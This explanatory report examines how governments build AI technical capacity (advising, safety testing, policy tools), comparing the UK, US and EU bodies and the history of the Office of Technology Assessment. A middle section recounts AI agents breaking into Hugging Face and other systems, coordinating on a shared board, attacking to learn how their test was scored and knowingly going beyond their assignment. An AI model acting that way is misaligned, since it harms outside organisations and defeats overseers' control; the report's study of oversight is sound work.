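# Technical capacity inside government for AI: advising, safety testing and building policy tools

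## What technical capacity in government means

Technical capacity in government is the staff, computing power, access and authority that let a state examine or build artificial intelligence (AI) systems itself. Companies train the most capable AI models and keep much of what they learn about them secret, so a government without its own technical staff learns about a new model mostly from the company that sells it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on US science and technology policy, says that as a result policymakers in Washington get few briefings, that these tend to be general and sanitised, and that some questions go unanswered because nobody has the resources to answer them.

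Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to close that gap. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the European Commission's AI Office. Their staff may advise decision-makers, test AI systems for danger, or build and run the tools that carry out a policy. The word "expertise" covers all three kinds of work, which makes it unhelpful to anyone setting up a unit, because each kind needs different things and goes wrong in different ways.

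### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier in spring may be ordinary by winter, and by then a developer elsewhere may have released a similar model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Government testers evaluate open-weight models too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American centre, lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

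An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, will do or can be made to do. Testing whether a model can write a working attack on a bank's server doesn't show whether it would attempt one unprompted, or whether it can be tricked into it by a user pretending to be a security researcher, so those need separate tests. IFP notes that scores also depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that gets the most out of the model. They then have to read long transcripts to see whether the model brute-forced a solution or failed because the question was faulty.

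*Red-teaming* is testing by people who deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules. If a red team finds a way to break the system, others can repeat it. If the team finds nothing in a week, the system may still be breakable, because another team or more time might turn up a way.

*Safeguards* are measures, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They also make testing harder, because a model that declines to answer reveals little about what it knows. Developers therefore often give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A government has to test a model without safeguards to learn how dangerous it is underneath, and test it again with them to learn how well they work.

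### One model release, from briefing to risk report

Suppose a company called Tarn tells a government in early March that it will release a frontier model, Heron, at the end of the month. The company, the model and all the figures about them are invented.

The technology minister asks an adviser whether to do anything before then. The adviser has four days. They ring Tarn's head of safety, two academics who have worked with Tarn's last model and an official at the national cyber security agency, read the company's draft risk report, and write two pages. The adviser concludes that Heron will probably let a moderately skilled criminal break into poorly defended networks faster than before, but has only medium confidence in this because most of the evidence comes from Tarn. They recommend that the minister warn hospitals and water companies now and not ask Tarn to delay.

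The adviser gives the minister a judgement, made by collecting what several people already knew about Heron and applying it to a decision due by Friday. It contains no new facts about Heron. The work needs little equipment, but it does need knowledgeable people who will take the adviser's calls and a minister who reads the two pages of advice.

When advice fails, the first sign is usually surprise. IFP's account of 2026 has a good deal of it. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models much better than their predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks on their own, the White House put together a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Yet IFP also writes that warnings of such a jump had been around for over a year. If that is right, Washington was not short of warnings. It was short of people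 with the time and standing to turn a warning into preparation, which is a different fault with a different remedy. (IFP wrote the paper to argue for a larger budget for the US centre, so it had reason to dwell on the scramble.)

After reading the two pages, the minister asks how good Heron really is at breaking into things. Phone calls won't settle the question, because only Tarn has measured this, and Tarn has a stake in the result.

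A tester gets a version of Heron without refusals ten days before release and has it try to break into 40 practice networks walled off from the internet, with five attempts at each. Heron breaks into 22, compared with 13 for Tarn's previous model. A colleague tests the version that the public will get and, after seven hours, finds a prompt that gets past its refusals. The break-in count is a measurement, and it is of little use unless the tester also reports the conditions: five attempts per network, the tools and time Heron had, and no help from a human expert. The tester must still judge whether the practice networks resemble a real hospital's, or should hand that question to someone who knows hospitals.

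Testers need access to the model, ideally before release (*pre-deployment access*), and the computing power to run it many times. The AI Security Institute says it has early access to leading models and priority use of publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much enlarged US centre with dedicated high-security computing facilities. Even so, most of the money goes on people. In IFP's estimate for a fully equipped US centre, computing comes to 8% of the bill for staff and overheads. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, and monitoring the field and running the evaluations another $13.7 million. IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates. That looks optimistic for frontier models, because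 once every new model can break into a set of practice networks, the minister can no longer use the results to find out which model is more dangerous.

A test has clearly failed if, a month after release, an ordinary user gets Heron to do what the tester reported it could not do. It has failed less visibly if the result arrives in April, or if a second team with the same model and tasks cannot reproduce it. Outsiders can notice these failures only if they can see the results. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026) that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the centre's tests are still as good as they were.

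Suppose a law requires Tarn to file a risk report before it releases Heron and to report serious incidents afterwards. To put the law into practice, somebody has to decide what a report must contain, build a secure way of sending it, make sure that the sender really is Tarn, name an official who reads it within five working days, and write down what that official does when something looks wrong. Turning a decision or law into something that works is called *implementation*, and the result is a *policy tool*. Tarn's report arrives on 20 March, and the system flags an empty field. The official reads the rest and sees that Tarn reports a success rate for Heron of 9 in 40 on practice networks, while the government's own tester found 22 in 40. The official sends Tarn a formal request for an explanation the same afternoon.

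That request depends on legal authority, since without it Tarn can refuse to answer. It also depends on maintenance, which is easier to forget. Companies change how they release models, a threshold that suited Heron will be wrong two models later, and the official who knew how to read the reports takes another job.

The worst way a reporting system can fail is that nobody reads the reports. This is hard to spot from outside because reports still arrive, get acknowledged and are added to the register. Counting the reports that led to a question might reveal the problem, as might listing incidents that appeared in newspapers before they reached the register, but counting the reports received will not. Sometimes there is no monitoring system to inspect. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November,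 ABC News noted, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' response.

The sorting is by product, not by person or job title. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A measurement can also become part of an instrument. For example, the US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluation when the government buys AI systems. These tests may look much like any others, but they can affect a purchase. Hiring for one product and expecting another does not work. An adviser without access to Heron cannot supply the figure of 22, and testers who produce that figure will not have set up a place for Tarn to send its report by doing so.

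### The three bodies and their names

The UK government created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its core work is testing and research. It examines leading models before and after release, publishes some of its testing software (a toolkit called Inspect), and has more than £15 million for research grants. Its subjects include cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, whether AI systems could evade attempts to control them, and how they might sway people's opinions. It also advises policymakers in the UK and allied governments. AISI does not list a licence, register or reporting scheme among its tasks.

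The American centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 (NIST 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, with a mandate that leaned more towards national security and foreign models. How much changed is debatable. The department promised a "pro-innovation, pro-science" body in its headline. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and welcomed that, according to its spokesman MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

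Official and press accounts give no date for the change from CAISI to CAISSI, but it can be narrowed to about two weeks. Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order covers agencies' websites, reports and policy documents, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. NIST edited its general AI page the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). The centre's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The order is the obvious cause of the change, though none of these accounts explicitly links the two.

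The order defines "superintelligence" as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, not as a machine that surpasses human beings at everything. CAISSI therefore tests the same kind of systems as CAISI did, and references to CAISI in documents from before October 2026 are to the same centre.

The latest renaming left the center's remit largely unchanged. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center, in wording from June 2025, as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (especially cyber, biological and chemical risks), examines foreign models for backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. By May 2026 it had completed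 more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It therefore mainly tests models, with some work on standards, and depends on companies agreeing to take part.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 and has kept the name. The office works mostly on implementing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, developers have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The office has a safety unit with technical staff, and the Commission can also call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for help with cybersecurity.

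### Budgets and staff

Published figures for these bodies disagree, and most of the disagreement goes away once one asks what each figure counts.

| Body | Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year | Funding per financial year | Undated | AI Security Institute |
| AISI | £120 million | Additional investment, period not stated | 24 October 2026 | The Straits Times |
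| AISI | More than 100 | Technical staff only | Undated | AI Security Institute |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Money from Congress | 8 November 2026 | ABC News |
| CAISSI | $11 million | Starting point for the 2027 budget request | 16 June 2026 | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISSI | About $15 million | Money from Congress for 2026 plus that year's share of a loan | 2026 | IFP |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | All staff | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
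| EU AI Office | Over 40 | Staff of the AI safety unit | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |

The American figures are the most confusing. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. IFP's figure of $15 million includes part of a $10 million loan that the centre could spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. It runs out, and the government granted it for a narrower purpose than the centre's present remit, so $10 million is the safer figure for what the centre can count on. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives $11 million without explaining the extra million. The slides use that figure as the base for a request to raise the centre's budget to $28 million in 2027, though IFP puts the same request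 at $27 million. The request came while NIST's laboratories as a whole faced a cut from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million at a bare minimum and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it.

AISI's £66 million is a yearly sum, but the £120 million may not be. The government announced the £120 million ahead of its October budget, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not give the number of years it covers. The money would raise AISI's yearly funding by less than half if spread over four years, and nearly triple it if spent in one. Until the government states the period, the two figures cannot be combined into a yearly budget. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, counting only the £66 million.

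*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports the AI Office figures that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, gave in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. Lower figures also circulate, of about 125 staff with 36 on safety, and most likely date from before the Office's more recent hiring. The 140 includes all staff, while AISI's 100 leaves out its policy, operations and strategy teams, so the two figures don't show which has the larger technical team. A closer comparison is with the Office's safety unit, where most of the 40 or so staff have technical backgrounds. NIST's description of CAISSI gives no staff figure, but IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee there at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people for a year, before any spending on computing.

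## Which work government staff must do themselves

None of the three bodies has the budget or staff to do all the work alone. For each task, a government can do the work in-house, buy it from a company or research group, or borrow people who know how to do it, often from a university that keeps paying part of their salary. The choice is easier for one task than for a whole unit. For Heron, the invented model, a contractor could have built the 40 practice networks and a tester on loan could have tried to break into them, but the formal request to Tarn had to come from an official.

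### The case for in-house staff

Like Tarn, the company that knows a model best also has a stake in how dangerous it looks, so a minister who has to act on its claims needs somebody independent to check them. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the research and staff that AI governance needs, add that companies are more likely to obey a rule if they think the regulator could catch them breaking it. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, so the number of government testers may matter as much as having any.

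Secrecy is a second reason to use government staff. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps defeat most people who try. Governments classify much of that knowledge, so somebody with a security clearance has to write that part of the test and mark the answers. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, lists full national-security testing, the evaluation of foreign models and classified threat assessments among the jobs that only the federal government can do. The brief also argues for cutting regulation, so the case for government testers doesn't depend on wanting to regulate AI. The argument from secrecy is limited, though, because contractors can hold clearances too, and the US centre's own remit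 is to lead unclassified evaluations.

An agency that buys technical work still needs staff who understand it. They have to specify a good test, notice when the contractor delivers a bad one, and know which results should change a decision. Reuel and colleagues give the example of MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration didn't fully understand it, and it was classified as low-risk, which spared it closer scrutiny. It later played a part in the crashes that grounded the aircraft. Reuel and colleagues also blame limited resources and pressure from industry. The need for staff who understand the work is a reason to put one or two capable people on each contract, which is much cheaper than a laboratory.

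Speed also matters, because a government that has to decide within days can't wait months to hire or contract. It can use only the people it already has or has arranged to call on. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models, Mythos and Fable, were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on them (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The US centre seems to have run tests only days beforehand, so it could work fast enough. But fast testing helps only if decision-makers use the results, and Transformer reported that the tests had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

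Borrowed staff can provide some of that speed. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* proposes preparing "emergency teams" of AI experts whom the government could bring in after a crisis. The experts would need to complete clearances, contracts and conflict-of-interest checks beforehand, and somebody in government would have to keep the list of experts current.

The last argument is about accountability. When a government stops a company from selling a product, or chooses not to, legislators should be able to question the person responsible, courts should be able to review the reasons, and voters should be able to remove the minister. They can do little of this to a contractor, who answers to the client. So officials have to make the decision themselves and understand it well enough to defend it. This doesn't settle who should run the tests, since an official can defend a decision that rests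 on somebody else's test. Keeping work inside government also doesn't guarantee that anybody will answer to the public. According to Transformer, the administration was responsible for the US centre's silence about its results, which began in June 2026.

### Rules that assumed methods nobody had

Some technical work can't be assigned to anyone because nobody knows how to do it. Reuel and colleagues looked for such cases in the EU's AI Act, the 2022 US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media. They compared what each text required with what researchers could do in four areas (data, computing power, models and outputs), and in every area they found requirements that researchers had no reliable method for meeting.

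The AI Act called for training sets with "appropriate statistical properties" to limit bias, but researchers had no agreed technical definition of fairness. Outsiders without access to a model's internals also had little chance of finding out what data it was trained on. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must then notify the European Commission. Nobody had a way to verify that a company was training such a model, so the rule depended on the company reporting it.

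Both the EU and the US wanted developers to evaluate and red-team their most powerful models, but many kinds of risk had no evaluations, and it was unclear how reliable the existing ones were. The US order also sought ways to detect synthetic content. Researchers had made progress on watermarks, which developers build into the content, but could not reliably spot AI-generated material without one. China required recommendation services to stop "negative information" from spreading, but no technique for steering a model's values worked every time. The survey by Reuel and colleagues gives examples of requirements that lacked reliable technical methods, but doesn't show what share of the requirements had this problem.

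The data gap has since narrowed, more through law than through science. Developers in the EU must publish a summary of their training data. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't done so and had stayed out of informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can now be fined for false or incomplete answers. But they still write the summaries themselves, and the duty to disclose is contested elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a similar Californian law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

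Evaluations have multiplied and governments now have teams to run them, but doubt remains about whether the evaluations measure the right thing. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a job on its own) has to attack a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw.

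Some of the American gaps closed because the requirement was removed when President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which happened in the first week of the new administration, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. The gap over computing power looks much the same, since the EU threshold still relies on notification by the developer. A government can't buy a method that doesn't exist, so it needs staff who can tell the drafters of a law that a clause is unenforceable, or who can commission the missing research.

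### "Developers know their models best"

It is mostly true that developers know their models best, so government testers may only repeat the developers' work, and less well. But developers can fail to notice what is in their own logs. OpenAI had the logs, the infrastructure and the model when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

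In another episode, four outside security researchers counted 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The edits were made by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and used the site as a noticeboard. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face affair, reviewed its existing records of more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems.

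Government staff need to know which records to ask an AI developer for and how to read them, and they need a reason to look that doesn't depend on the company's interests. They don't need to know the model better than its developer does.

### "Salaries cannot compete"

The US government pays technical staff much less than the AI industry does. Salvador and colleagues put the 2025 ceiling for most federal salaries at $195,200, or $250,600 with every bonus, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. A recruit from industry may also have to sell shares in technology companies.

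People still apply. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years in cohorts of 1,000, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. AI safety policy fellowships in 2026 drew 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Expressing interest takes little effort, and neither figure measures how many of these people could evaluate a frontier model. But a testing team needs only dozens of such people, and a few do join government. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, is head of AI safety at the US centre, according to Transformer.

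Borrowing staff from industry gets round the pay gap but can create conflicts of interest. Salvador and colleagues propose a reserve of industry staff who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their jobs. That would suit an engineer who helps a tax office choose software, but not one who tests their employer's next model or a rival's. The pay gap is therefore hardest to get round for the jobs in which independence matters most, so a government should use whatever salary exceptions it can get for those posts.

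### "Independent evaluators can do the work"

Independent evaluators can pay staff more than a ministry can, and they can start work sooner. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues thought there were too few of these evaluators to rely on. In 2026, an independent evaluator investigated the most serious AI incident then known and published a detailed account of the access it had.

The evaluator was METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. On 29 July 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published on 26 August, describes their work. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's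 models.

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates), chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check the new set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

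From this material they established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and many had been given impossible tasks. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. A government could hardly have expected to learn more in four weeks about what these agents did and why.

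However, OpenAI set the boundaries. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, agreed to seven questions (one of which it had asked for) and could redact any non-public information. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. The agreement left out roughly what a regulator would ask about first: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the full extent of the security breach, whether the agents had attacked anyone else from the same board, whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

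The investigators' access depended on goodwill, and they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't grant it.

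A government can ask questions that METR had agreed not to ask. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) made 16 demands of OpenAI. They cover every document about the intrusion, the safety measures in force during the tests, any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models, and the harm to anyone affected. OpenAI must also name every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of its testing, and hand over the related documents. It may not destroy anything relevant, and if a document no longer exists, it must say who destroyed it and why. An evaluator cannot impose these duties, and a company is unlikely to accept them voluntarily.

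Compulsion can be slow, though. California served its own subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November the state sued, alleging among other things that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If California is right, METR got more raw evidence in six days by consent than the state got in about seven weeks by subpoena. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. OpenAI reported the cases itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's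 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says that it has dealt constructively with the state, and no court has ruled.

Similarly, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for details of the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests a company runs before releasing a model. On 5 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations might open that month or in January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

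If Alabama or California got everything it asked for, someone would have to read it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR's team had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes sometimes took the team a long time to catch. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A state legal office with no technical staff would face the same problem and be less able to notice it.

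An outside body can analyse the evidence, perhaps better than most governments could, but somebody with legal power has to decide what evidence companies must produce. A government could demand the records itself and hire an evaluator to analyse them, provided that its own staff set the questions and the evaluator doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for future work.

### "In-house experts can be captured"

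Capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of those it should be watching, or of whoever controls its budget. Reuel and colleagues see industry capture in standard-setting, where regulators rely on standards bodies, which in turn rely on experts from the companies concerned. This does little harm when everyone wants devices to work together, but more when a standard determines how much a developer must spend on safety. Political capture can happen without industry involvement, and the US centre's informal reporting line to a White House office, described in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), has raised that worry.

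The objection is partly valid, but staying out of government is no protection, as METR's dependence on goodwill shows. The article in Asterisk argues that AI laws which rely on a cooperative executive are brittle, and that oversight should be spread over several independent bodies. Something similar happened without planning after the Hugging Face attack, when METR, two American states and the European Commission all asked questions. No single company or politician could have silenced all four. However, this duplicated work, because OpenAI had to answer overlapping questions and each government needed people able to follow the answers. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep some capacity outside any one ministry, but it doesn't justify leaving the ministry with none.

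### Choosing for each task

The need for legal authority settles the most cases, because officials must do any task that consists of using a public power, however many consultants are available. Secrecy comes next, because it limits the work to people with clearances, whoever employs them. For the remaining tasks, the choice between in-house work and the other two options depends on how many outsiders have no stake in the result. Urgent work can usually still go to outsiders if the government signs an agreement with them before it needs them.

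| Task | Secrecy | Urgency | Need for legal authority | Outside suppliers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to delay or block a model | High | Days | Essential | None | In-house |
| Demand a developer's records after an incident | Medium | Days | Essential | None | In-house |
| Test a model for help with chemical or biological weapons | High | Days to weeks | Useful for getting access | Few with clearances | In-house, with cleared specialists on loan |
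| Check the quality of a contractor's evaluation | Medium | Weeks | None | Few without a stake | In-house |
| Analyse agents' transcripts after an incident | Medium | Weeks | Needed to obtain them, not to read them | Few | Buy, with in-house staff setting the questions |
| Build practice networks for cyber tests | Low | Months | None | Many | Buy |
| Help hospitals and banks prepare after a sudden jump in models' hacking ability | Medium | Days | None | Some | Borrow, under agreements signed in advance |
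| Review companies' summaries of their training data | Low | Months | Needed to demand corrections | Some, mostly in universities | Borrow reviewers; an official signs the demands |

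## What advisers can do, and where advice stops

A government's adviser may be one person in a leader's office, a member of a volunteer council, an analyst for a legislature or an expert on a panel attached to a regulator. These arrangements differ mainly in how the advisers reach an answer and whether they can require anyone to hand over information.

### One adviser in a leader's office

A personal adviser decides alone what to advise. Nobody votes and there may be no written report, so the advice can reach a prime minister the same day. Its quality depends on who the adviser is and what they can find out.

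Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the UK Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and chief technology officer of AISI. Leung then gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became AISI's Vice-Chair and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An adviser who also holds a post at AISI can tell ministers how far to trust a test result, even before AISI publishes it. But ministers sometimes need to hear that AISI's work is weak or poor value, and its vice-chair is badly placed to tell them.

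Leung's new advisory post covers security, while the old one was much wider. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with a UK-Ukraine AI deal, and with setting up AI Growth Zones and building up AISI. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course". When one person does the whole job, a resignation can leave a government with no adviser.

### The president's science council and its AI risk report

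The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists of volunteers from outside the US government and can approve a report by discussing it and voting. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record one such meeting, livestreamed in April 2024 under President Biden. The members discussed a report on AI in scientific research for nearly an hour and approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. One recommendation was that funding agencies require researchers to plan for responsible use of AI.

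President Trump launched a new council of up to 24 members in January 2025 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). He named the first 13 in March 2026. Almost all were current or former chief executives of big technology companies, with hardly any university scientists among them (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026).

This council now has to assess the risks of AI at the request of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has four leaders and no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. At its first meeting, in October 2026, it agreed to commission a report from PCAST on cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's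 AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on how much responsibility the federal government should have for the technology. This is probably the same report, with PCAST doing the work. If the 120 days began in early October, the report is due around the end of January 2027.

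A council made up mostly of technology executives will probably advise on how far the government should oversee their own industry. Their inside knowledge is useful, but readers will want to check their evidence, which will be hard while the US testing centre publishes nothing. Even if the council sees the centre's unpublished results, the public will have to trust the council's account of them.

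### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge technical programmes on the word of the agencies that wanted to run them. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. That year Congress created an advisory body of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, last updated in 2020, gives a detailed history. (The Service is another of Congress's support agencies, and in 1995 some members wanted it to inherit OTA's work.)

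An OTA study began with a request from a committee chair, OTA's board, or the director after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus the director, who had no vote. Staff defined the question, hired contractors and consulted outside specialists and interest groups. After peer review, the finished assessment gave Congress several policy options, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* describes, but did not recommend any of them. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this restraint in 2006, arguing that many legislators don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a reliable account of the pros and cons so they can make up their own minds.

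Federal agencies had to supply data when OTA asked, and a majority of its board could issue a subpoena. But the law barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it had to rely on others for any new measurements.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices. AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007) puts the final year's budget at about $22 million, probably the amount before Congress took back $0.7 million. Congress capped the staff at 143 from 1985, and the often-cited figure of about 200 seems to include contractors. OTA produced about 750 publications, including many background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

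Critics mainly complained that OTA was slow, duplicated the work of other agencies and was biased. A thorough report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived after Congress had decided. The fiercest quarrel about bias was over OTA's work on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alleged that part of OTA had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed study. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Declining to recommend a policy had not protected OTA, because a finding that a weapon won't work is itself a reason not to buy it.

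Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995. Republicans had just won the House after 40 years in the minority, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* links the closure to a political pledge to cut legislative staff. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, conceded that it had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. A compromise to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million and about 50 fewer jobs, did not pass. A Senate committee objected that a merger would harm the Service.

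The complaints about duplication and unread reports dated from at least 1979, and OTA had survived them for 16 years. They probably made it an easy target in 1995, but the difference that year was a new majority in Congress that wanted to make cuts.

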